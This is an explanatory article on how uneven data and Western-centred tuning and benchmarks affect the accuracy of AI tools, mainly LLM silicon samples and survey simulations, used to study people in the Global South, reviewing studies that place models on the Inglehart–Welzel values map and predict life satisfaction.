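# AI tools in Global South research: unequal representation and its effects on findings

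## What AI tools do in research, and how unequal data enters them

Social scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that once needed interviewers, research assistants and field surveys. AI systems learn from existing text and images, and rich countries have supplied far more of that material than poor ones. When researchers apply these systems to people in Africa, Asia or Latin America, the results can be less accurate than for people in the United States or Europe, and the errors can end up in published findings.

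Most of the tools are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on them. Some researchers use an LLM in place of survey respondents. The instruction describes a person, such as a 45-year-old farmer in northern Ghana, and the model fills in the questionnaire as that person might. Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample. Cultural prompting is a simpler technique in which the instruction names only a country or culture.

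Researchers also use LLMs for coding, which in the social sciences means labelling passages of text by theme or category so they can be counted and compared. Computer scientists tend to call this annotation. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a book-length study of AI in developing countries, used Claude, DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models to code its unstructured data. Other AI systems take measurements from images, such as estimating how poor a village is from a satellite photograph. Scholars also increasingly use chatbots and AI search tools to find and summarize literature.

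Developers build an LLM in two stages. They first train it on text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the real text. Over trillions of fragments, the model picks up grammar and facts, along with the writers' opinions and habits. Developers then tune it to human preferences. People write sample answers or mark the better of two outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Outside researchers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

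### Three senses of representation

Representation inequality is a difference between groups in how far they appear in a system's data, how accurately the system describes them, or how often it cites them. The three can come apart:

- **Presence in the data.** Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria and little digitized text, while Finnish, with a few million speakers, has plenty.
- **Accuracy of description.** An LLM may have learned from a great deal of text about Nigerians and still predict wrongly how they would answer a question about trust.
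- **Voice in what the system cites.** A chatbot may describe Kenyan land reform correctly and refer the reader only to authors in Britain.

Inaccuracy harms research most when the error is non-random, meaning that its size or direction differs between groups. Such error can create false differences between groups or hide real ones. If a model instead overstated trust by five points in every country, comparisons between countries would still be accurate. A related fault is flattening, where the system produces smaller differences between people, groups or places than actually exist. A flattened silicon sample can be useless for studying disagreement even when its average is correct.

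### WEIRD samples, a values survey and a disputed label

Psychology's data were skewed towards Western populations long before LLMs existed. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) popularized the term WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations that dominate the field's samples. It cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68 per cent of the people studied were American and 96 per cent came from Western industrialized countries. Those countries hold about 12 per cent of the world's population. In social psychology's top journal, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

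A narrow sample matters mainly when populations differ and the people sampled are not typical. Henrich and colleagues looked for both problems in the available comparative studies, contrasting industrialized with small-scale societies, Western with non-Western ones, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. Results varied substantially between populations, even for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. People from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies were frequently the outliers.

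The authors expected many similarities among humans, but argued that psychologists could not yet tell which findings were universal. Their evidence was thin in places, especially for small-scale societies, and some apparent differences may only reflect how participants understood an unfamiliar experiment. The later study *Which Humans?* extended the comparison to LLMs.

To check how an LLM portrays a country, researchers need answers from people who live there. The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) describes the survey's stratified random samples and carefully translated questionnaires, with participants from 66 countries. The questions cover religion, migration, politics, security and other topics. In one well-known question,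 respondents choose between trusting most people and being very careful with them. Regional surveys such as Afrobarometer offer more local insight, but they are hard to combine because their wording, sampling and timing differ. The WVS itself captures mainstream opinion in a country better than the full range, and it offers no benchmark for a country it has never covered.

"Global South" is a loose label for most countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania outside the rich industrial world. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners about the term for *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*. Some took it to mean certain regions, others low and middle incomes, and others a colonial past. They objected that it groups very different societies together and has connotations of backwardness and technological illiteracy. Some use it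 anyway because it gets their work noticed by Western readers and funders. Others prefer "Majority World", which sounds better but is just as broad.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming the region, country or community instead of using "Global South". This is more respectful and also more precise, since a tool that works in Brazil may fail in Chad. The broad label is still useful here because most of these countries, with China as the large exception, have had a small part in building AI and in producing the data behind it.

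### Missing text

Unequal data enters research results in at least four ways: missing text, text about a group written by outsiders, tuning and defaults set elsewhere, and validation on Western benchmarks. Missing text is the easiest to measure. Offline people write little that a web crawler can collect. In 2025, only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *Internet coverage alone cannot close the digital divide, World Bank says*.

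The gap between languages is also wide, though estimates of its size differ. The World Bank's August 2026 analysis uses data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which Google, Hugging Face and others have derived training sets for LLMs. The table compares the language shares in that data with the numbers of speakers in the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) and with a rival estimate from the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025).

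| Language | Share of world population speaking it, 2025 | Share of web addresses in Common Crawl, February 2026 | Share of web content, Observatory estimate, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 42.6% | 20.1% |
| Chinese (speakers: Mandarin) | 15% | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Hindi | 7.6% | no separate figure | 3.8% |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

In Common Crawl, Russian, German and Japanese each have more pages than Chinese. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet argues that the most widely consulted statistics on languages online are biased because they ignore how many websites are multilingual. The Observatory estimates each language's share of content indirectly, starting from the number of its speakers who are online and adjusting for traffic and similar indicators. It claims a margin of error of 20 per cent either way. Because it assumes that content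 tends to follow speakers, its estimates will tend to show that pattern.

Common Crawl's count also has weaknesses. The organization says it assigns each page one primary language, using software that can identify 160 languages, though people speak more than 7,000. The true share of English on the web is therefore uncertain. For LLMs, the Common Crawl figure seems more relevant, because developers draw on that archive.

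Hindi is underrepresented on the web. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet estimates that it accounts for 3.8 per cent of online content but 5.7 per cent of speakers, using the Observatory's own method of counting speakers. W3Techs, which tracks the languages of websites, finds Hindi on fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. Ready-made training data is even more skewed towards English, which accounted for about 61 per cent of the training datasets on Hugging Face, a leading repository for AI models and data, in June 2026. Video is more balanced, which gives developers of speech and video models a better starting point. The World Bank's 2025 report puts English at 21 per cent of YouTube videos and Hindi at 7.6 per cent.

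A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech available for training AI, however many people speak it. Swahili and Zulu are low-resource languages, while Catalan and Swedish are not. The World Bank reports that LLMs scored about 45 percentage points lower, on average, in 16 low-resource African languages than in English and French on tests of language understanding, mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge. This average across models does not show the gap for any one model, least of all the newest. In the same analysis, the World Bank reports that ChatGPT recognizes only 10 to 20 per cent of Hausa sentences, but this figure may well be out of date because ChatGPT has run on many different models since 2022.

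LLMs perform poorly in some languages partly because of how software splits text into fragments before the model processes it. A model trained on languages in the Latin alphabet tends to split other scripts into many more pieces, which can destroy the structure of words. Poor performance may also discourage people from using AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such countries have about 20 per cent fewer AI users, as a share of population, than expected from their social and economic circumstances.

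AI developers can fill some gaps in the data with text that other models generate, but repeated training on such text makes a model favour the most common patterns and represent groups already scarce in the data even less. Keeping human-written text in the training data may prevent this.

### Text written by outsiders

A group can appear often in the data and still have written little of it. Fortune (2025) reported that where a language has few digital sources, the available text leans towards legal documents, religious texts and Wikipedia entries. A model can learn a lot of vocabulary from these texts but very little about how people discuss marriage or money at home. Descriptions of such groups in English are far easier to find. By one estimate in the World Bank's 2025 report, nearly 98 per cent of scientific papers are in English. Scholars everywhere publish in English, so this is weak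 evidence about who wrote the papers, but it does mean that a model learns about most societies in a language other than their own.

In the World Bank's 2026 analysis, researchers found that several LLMs built in developed countries repeatedly associated some groups in India with good qualities and others with bad ones. The World Bank attributes this to assumptions common in the countries where the models were built. That may be right, but Indian writers also have prejudices about Indian groups, and a model could have learned the pattern from them. Someone would have to trace the associations back to the training text to distinguish between these explanations.

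### Tuning and defaults set elsewhere

The people who decide what counts as a good answer from an AI model usually work for companies in a few countries. In May 2026, half of the AI models in the research group Epoch AI's database came from the United States and 24 per cent from China. Among frontier models, those in the top ten for computing power when released, the American share was 71 per cent. The World Bank warns that models reflect their makers' norms and defaults even when used in places where those norms do not hold.

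Data labelling, the marking and sorting of material for training, has grown fast in India, Kenya and the Philippines. But the client usually writes the instructions, so a worker in Nairobi may be applying a standard set in California. A company that also learns from its users' ratings learns mostly from users in richer countries. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user from high-income countries as from low-income ones.

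Tuning can also deliberately remove answers that a simulation needs. Zhou and colleagues put WVS questions to five LLMs, all now old. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less like those of WEIRD countries, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights principles. The study used three of the five tested models, GPT-4, BLOOM and Qwen, to assess the answers. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know his wife's whereabouts. A company has good reason to train that agreement out of a public assistant, but a researcher who wants to know how men in a particular country would answer needs it left in. None of these figures separates the effect of tuning from that of the underlying training text.

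### Validation on Western benchmarks

Testing would catch many of these errors if it took place where they occur, but mostly it does not. Zhou and colleagues cite counts showing that 73 per cent of papers at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, focused on Western populations from 2016 to 2020, as did 84 per cent of those at FAccT, a major conference on fairness in AI, from 2018 to 2022. The focus varies by field, and at ICWSM, a conference on social media research, only 37 per cent of papers relied solely on Western data. These counts are only indirect evidence about testing, because they describe the people in the studies rather than the benchmarks that developers use.

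Arabic is a more direct example. Developers tend to train and test models on the formal written language, but more than 400 million people speak dialects that differ markedly from it. In one experiment described by the World Bank, researchers replaced a single key term in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent. A leading model's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to about 65, and another's from 90 to about 55. The formal test alone would have made both models seem ready for use with Egyptian speakers.

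A group affiliated with the University of Oxford used records from British emergency departments to train a model to triage suspected COVID-19 patients. The group found that the model's performance dropped sharply when tested on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where patients differed in age, background and patterns of disease.

Google Health's tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 per cent of the photographs nurses took in Thai clinics, because the lighting there did not match the conditions in its training images. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. Adding more Thai patients to the training data would not have solved either problem if their photographs had been taken in good light.

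## Placing countries on a map of cultural values

Researchers who study whose values an LLM reflects often use a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey (WVS). The map reduces each country's answers to two numbers and plots them as a point. An LLM that answers the same questions also gets a point, and its distance from a country's point measures how far their answers differ.

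The meaning of that distance depends on the prompt. If the prompt names no country, the answers show the model's defaults. If it asks how Egyptians would answer, they show what the model can report about Egypt. A model whose defaults look American may still describe Egypt well. The best-known findings of Western bias concern defaults, but a researcher building a silicon sample depends mostly on how well the model can describe the country being studied.

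### How the map works

Ten indicators determine a country's position on the map's two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. Societies near the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those near the self-expression end give more weight to tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

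| Axis | Indicator | Answer that moves a country towards the secular-rational or self-expression end |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God | God matters little |
| | Qualities children should learn | Independence and perseverance, more than faith and obedience |
| | Abortion | Justifiable |
| | National pride | Less proud |
| | More respect for authority in future | A bad thing |
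| Survival to self-expression | Most important national aims | More say for the people and free speech, over order and stable prices |
| | Happiness | Happier |
| | Homosexuality | Justifiable |
| | Signing a petition | Has done it |
| | Trust | Most people can be trusted |

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) place an LLM on the map by describing a population in a prompt, such as adults living in Argentina, and asking what share of them would choose each answer to a survey question. They repeat the request ten times and average the shares. For homosexuality, rated from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), they then calculate the mean answer from these averages.

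Suppose that mean is 5. Across all WVS respondents, the mean is 3.58 and the standard deviation is 3.21, so the model's answer is (5 − 3.58) / 3.21 = 0.44 standard deviations towards self-expression. The model's coordinate on an axis is the average of these scores across the items on that axis. The researchers apply the same arithmetic to real respondents' answers.

On this scale, most countries lie within about 0.7 of zero on each axis, and the average country is 0.40 from the centre. Other studies derive the axes using principal component analysis and rescale the result to fit the published map. Their distances are much larger, so the numbers from one study cannot be compared with those from another.

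### Early tests of default answers

The finding that LLMs resemble people in rich Western countries became widely known in 2023. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues put WVS questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries on 262 variables, far more of the survey than the map uses. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

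The researchers then calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked each country's average answers and compared this with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 countries. The correlation was −.70, where −1 would mean that resemblance fell in a straight line as distance grew. GPT's resemblance to a country also correlated at .85 with both income per head and the United Nations' Human Development Index, and at .69 with internet use. Wealth therefore fits the pattern at least as well as Western culture does, and these correlations cannot separate the two.

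Atari and colleagues found the same tilt in a task outside the survey. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that belong together. Hair and beard share a category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair by category, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. However, GPT was an outlier among all the human populations on two of the main statistical dimensions of the WVS answers, so its answers did not simply match those of Americans.

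Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave a version of Anthropic's Claude questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international polls. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) summarize the results in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond could bring the answers closer to that country's, but it could also produce stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Turkish or Chinese brought no consistent improvement.

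Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, brought the Inglehart–Welzel map into this debate by putting its ten questions to five GPT models in English and comparing the answers with those of 107 countries. When the prompt described only an average human being, the models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They then tried cultural prompting, which tells the model that it is an average person born and living in a given country. This worked better with models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but for some countries it did nothing or made the match worse. Cultural prompting has since become a commonly recommended remedy.

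### Where four 2026 models place 40 countries

Daryani and colleagues repeated the exercise with four newer models (Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) and added a test of change over time. They chose 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, including in its latest wave. This gave them 134 country-waves (one country in one round of the survey). They used three versions of the prompt. One mentioned only "a population of adults", another named the country, and the third named both the country and the year of the fieldwork.

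| Result | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, no country named | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Average error, country named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average error, country and year named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Countries placed nearest their latest survey (of 36 that moved) | 56% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| Average lag behind the latest survey | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
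| Share of real change reproduced (median of ten steadily moving countries) | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Reversals reproduced (of six) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The errors in the table are distances from each country's most recent surveyed position. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of about 0.40. The models' defaults were further off than that, but all four models did much better when the country was named, so they clearly contain more information about countries than their defaults reflect.

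The defaults are still close to where Atari and colleagues found them. In all four models, Uruguay and Argentina were among the five countries whose portraits differed least from the default. The United States was among the five in three models. "Western" is a loose description of such a default, since the default seems to fit Uruguay as well as it fits the United States.

Daryani and colleagues give no averages by region or income, but the top and bottom of their ranking do not suggest a simple divide between rich and poor countries. The models were most accurate for Iran, with an average error of 0.09, followed by Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and the Philippines. They were least accurate for Thailand, with an average error of 0.40, followed by South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Egypt. Japanese text is plentiful on the web, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the errors.

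Egypt's average error is 0.30, but the error for individual models ranges from 0.12 for Gemini to 0.48 for Qwen. Egypt's true position is also less certain than most, because the researchers left questions about God, abortion and homosexuality out of its score. The Egyptian data had too few answers to them in at least one survey wave. These questions are probably among those on which Egyptians differ most from the models' defaults.

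Even when the country was named, Claude placed countries 0.04 too far towards self-expression, GPT 0.09 and Qwen 0.12, while Gemini showed no such tilt. On the axis from traditional to secular values, Qwen made countries slightly too secular and the other three made them slightly too traditional. Flattening was limited to three of the eight combinations of model and axis. Claude's countries spread only 65 per cent as widely as the real ones between traditional and secular values, and were also slightly compressed between survival and self-expression. Qwen's spread 77 per cent as widely as the real ones between survival and self-expression. In the other five combinations, the spread was statistically indistinguishable from the real one.

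### Change over time

The models were much weaker on history. For the 36 countries that had moved noticeably on the map, Daryani and colleagues found that each model's undated description best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. The latest survey is itself several years old (the WVS last surveyed Nigeria in 2018, for example), so the descriptions may be even more out of date.

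These lags are less reliable than they seem, because no survey comes after the latest one and any error can only move the best match to an earlier survey. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would select the latest about 30 per cent of the time, not far below Claude's 36 per cent. Average distances are better evidence, and they suggest that the portraits are fairly recent. For every model, the average distance was smallest for the latest wave and grew with the age of the survey.

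Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy for the latest survey. The researchers also used dated prompts to trace each country's path across all its surveys. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, among them Brazil, Thailand and Turkey, the models reproduced only between 45 and 68 per cent of the real movement. They exaggerated the movement of Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, which had barely changed. Random variation in a model's answers tends to add movement, so it could explain the exaggeration but could not easily explain the understatement.

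The models got the direction of change right for 83 to 92 per cent of the countries that moved. But most of these countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by assuming that they all modernized in the same way. To test for this, the researchers shuffled each model's changes between periods, comparing, for example, its change for 2005 to 2012 with the country's real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model had captured when each country changed, shuffling should have made the match worse. It did so in every version of the test for Gemini, in some versions for Claude and GPT, and in none for Qwen.

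The models had the most trouble reproducing reversals, in which a country's values moved one way and then turned back. This happened in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Across the 24 pairings of model and country, the models turned sharply at the right survey seven times, and they also covered at least half the real distance in only four of these: Japan (Claude and GPT), Indonesia (GPT) and Jordan (Gemini). Claude fell just short for India, at 48 per cent. Zimbabwe had the largest swing of the six, but no model reproduced more than a quarter of it, so a researcher who simulated Zimbabweans in 2001, 2012 and 2020 would see a fairly static society.

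Daryani and colleagues point out that the models may contain historical information that a simple instruction does not bring out. They did not try giving the models historical context or asking them to reason about a country's past first.

### Naming the country or changing the language

The effect of cultural prompting depends on how the prompt is worded. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested four models on 101 WVS questions for 13 countries, including Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Kenya and India. The prompts were in a language the WVS had used for interviews in each country, such as Arabic for Egypt, Hindi for India and English for Kenya. The researchers measured how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the national results than a plain question in English did. With the plain question, the gap was between 0.31 and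 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number in the table means that the prompt made the match worse.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Kenya" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

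Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models, but for Claude it did no better than role play. Most researchers who build silicon samples ask for role play, so they may be using the weaker method. Even the best prompts closed only about a fifth of the gap. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because the model had to choose a single answer, which cannot match a population whose members disagree.

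The gains from forecasting were largest for countries whose values differ clearly from the models' defaults. Jordan had the largest gain with GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.093 for India, compared with 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Britain. Its default had more error to correct for India, so the larger gain does not mean that it described Indians better than Britons.

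The models adjusted well on questions about religion but poorly on questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated Indians' trust in institutions relative to the world average and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Models built for particular languages did not solve the problem. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from the survey results for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when asked for a forecast, while all four general models moved closer.

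In this experiment, changing the language alone had little effect or worsened the results. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found it more helpful. They tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 144 WVS questions, asking for the share of people who would choose each option. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's shares match the country's exactly. For China, the average across models rose from 0.812 with an English prompt to 0.837 with a Chinese one. Telling the model in English to pretend to be Chinese gave 0.836, and doing both gave 0.859. Across ten countries and several kinds of prompt, switching to the local language helped in more than 82 per cent of cases.

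Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found otherwise. They collected 332,640 answers from ten models released in or before early 2025, using 11 languages and countries that included Egypt and India. Naming the culture in the prompt improved the match between the models' answers and people's values more than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. On individualism, for example, the average correlation between models and people across countries was .36 with local-language prompts, .59 when those prompts also named the culture, and .78 with English prompts that named it. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

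The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues scored how close a model came to each country's spread of answers, whereas a correlation measures how well a model orders the countries. A prompt can improve one score without improving the other. For now, naming the country is the better-supported method, and a local-language prompt is worth testing against real answers before use.

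The language test with favourable results did not cover the countries with the lowest default scores. When the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages, none of them Arabic or Burmese. Wedgwood and colleagues provide evidence on Egypt, but Myanmar was not among the 13 countries they studied.

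A high default score can also mislead, because a country whose people answer much as humanity does on average will look close to almost any moderate set of answers. Liu and colleagues therefore compared DeepSeek-R1 with the average human distribution. By that standard, the model fitted the United States about as well as expected, some other rich countries better, and most countries worse, including Chile, Egypt, Myanmar and Libya. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model was no closer to Chinese opinion than comparable American models were.

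### How far the scores can be trusted

All these tests treat an LLM's answers as a stable measurement, and Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, argue that often they are not. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models, most of them small or old by 2026 standards. They repeated each question with the same prompt to measure random variation, and then asked it with 30 different introductions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they calculated

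noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between prompts) / variation between models.

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the study's version of the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Larger and more expensive models were not necessarily more stable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini did on two. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in response to 25 of 29 reworded prompts.

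This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks models or quotes a model's exact coordinates, but it does less damage to the finding of a Western tilt. The ratio compares noise with differences between models, so models that all lean the same way will be hard to tell apart even if every one of them is far from Egypt. Every model that answered enough questions to appear on the map was in the self-expression half, and the friendly and combative tones tended to push the models further in that direction. Nguyen and Ahmad accept that the tilt is robust, but they doubt that training data explains it, since the Chinese models showed it too.

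None of the experiment's prompts named a country, so it covered only the models' defaults. Other studies have found that naming one helps, and that finding has held up under different wordings. In the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country prompt improved the match, but the size of the improvement varied so much that a figure for one prompt is a poor guide to another. The results on change over time come from a single study with one basic wording, and nobody has yet shown that they hold with a different one.

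Asking for shares instead of a single answer seems to make results steadier. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options or changed the worked examples in their prompts, the new country scores correlated with the old ones at .966 or higher for every model. These changes were milder than a switch from a neutral to a combative tone. The correlation would also stay high if every country's score shifted by the same amount.

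Results also depend on how researchers generate and score the model's answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the WVS in three languages and five countries. The results changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned before answering, and on whether the software always took the most likely answer or sampled from several. Depending on the set-up, a test could overstate or understate a model's similarity to people. Two common measures of that similarity agreed only weakly.

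Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions were correlated in the same way as people's answers. A model could match the average answer to each question quite well and still get these correlations wrong. A map of national averages cannot show this error, which matters to researchers who simulate individuals or compare groups within a country.

The choice of questions can also make a model look better than it is. The map gives much weight to religion, where models adjust well to a named country, and has no question about trust in government or the courts, where they adjust badly. It does include abortion and homosexuality, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models strongly flattened the differences between countries on both. They measured variation between countries as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For views on homosexuality, this was 0.59 in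 people's answers and between 0.10 and 0.29 in the models', depending on the prompt.

Some models could not be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion under all of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Dropping the refused questions would make such models easier to score, but would also remove some of the items that best distinguish one society from another.

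A model may also score well because its training data included the survey results, which the WVS publishes by country and wave. The weak results on change suggest that the models were not simply reproducing these tables, since a model that could do so should have matched Zimbabwe's reversal. They may still have learned where countries stand from published summaries. Accuracy on these ten familiar indicators is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how people in Zimbabwe or Egypt would answer a question that survey researchers have not yet asked there.

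## Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

An LLM can place a country correctly on a map of values and still misjudge the people who live there. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four LLMs to predict how satisfied 64,000 real people were with their lives. Governments increasingly treat life satisfaction as a measure of progress, but good surveys of it are expensive, and poorer countries have fewer of them. A model that could estimate life satisfaction from routine data would be useful there. The researchers tested how far current models fall short of that, and they explicitly do not propose replacing surveys.

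The study randomly sampled 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Up to 46 of each person's survey answers were written into a short profile, which named their country and covered topics such as age, education, work, health, religion and trust in government. The profile left out the person's own answer to the life satisfaction question. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each used the profile to predict that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

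The researchers used two statistical models as benchmarks. Ordinary least squares (OLS) regression gives each characteristic a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. Lasso regression works similarly but drops characteristics that do little to improve the prediction. The researchers set the weights in both models using the real answers of 80 per cent of the respondents, then tested the models on the other 20 per cent.

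### The size of the errors

The main measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the predicted and the real score, whichever of the two is higher. If three people report 8, 6 and 3 and a model predicts 7 for all of them, then

MAE = (|8 − 7| + |6 − 7| + |3 − 7|) / 3 = 2.

Both regressions had an MAE of 1.37 points. GPT and Llama had 1.57, Gemma had 1.80, and Claude was in between, so the LLMs were 0.20 to 0.43 points worse. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare the larger figure with the effect of a major life event such as unemployment or marriage. This gives a sense of scale, but unemployment lowers the satisfaction of a whole group, whereas a model's errors for individuals can partly cancel out when a researcher averages them.

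The study's preprint, which Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) titled *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gives the average and spread of the scores.

| Source | Average life satisfaction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 |

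Gemma's scores were a full point too low on average, which probably accounts for much of its larger error. A researcher could correct a constant shift like this with even a small local survey. The prompt may have contributed a little, because it asked for a score from 0 to 10 while the WVS scale runs from 1 to 10, but the other three models had the same prompt and their averages were much closer.

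If real scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.28, predicting the average score for everyone would produce an MAE of about 1.8. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but by this rough estimate Gemma hardly improved on that baseline, and GPT and Llama were about halfway between it and the regressions.

The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, smallest for those between 6 and 8, and larger again near 10. The regressions showed a milder version of the same pattern. The models are least reliable for very dissatisfied people, who are often the people governments most want to find.

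### Whether the comparison is fair

The regressions were trained on about 51,000 real answers to the question, whereas the LLMs were trained on none of them. The regressions' score therefore shows how well a profile can predict life satisfaction after a survey has been done, not what a researcher could achieve in a country without one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues accept that the LLMs did worse partly because nobody had calibrated them for the task.

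The random split gave the regressions a further advantage, because they were trained on other people from the same countries as the people they were tested on. Holding out whole countries would better test the situation in which a researcher might want to use an LLM. The LLMs seem to have had an advantage too, because their prompts named the country, which is not among the 46 predictors listed for the regressions.

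Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, came closer to this better test because their regressions made predictions for countries that were not in the training data. Using national figures from 125 countries, they predicted what share of their compatriots people think would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 4.60 percentage points, about the same as OLS (4.79) and Lasso (4.66). Llama 4 Maverick had 7.00, GPT-4o mini 13.23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.77. So an LLM can match a regression when the regression has no data from the country either, at least for a national average, though three of the four LLMs did not.

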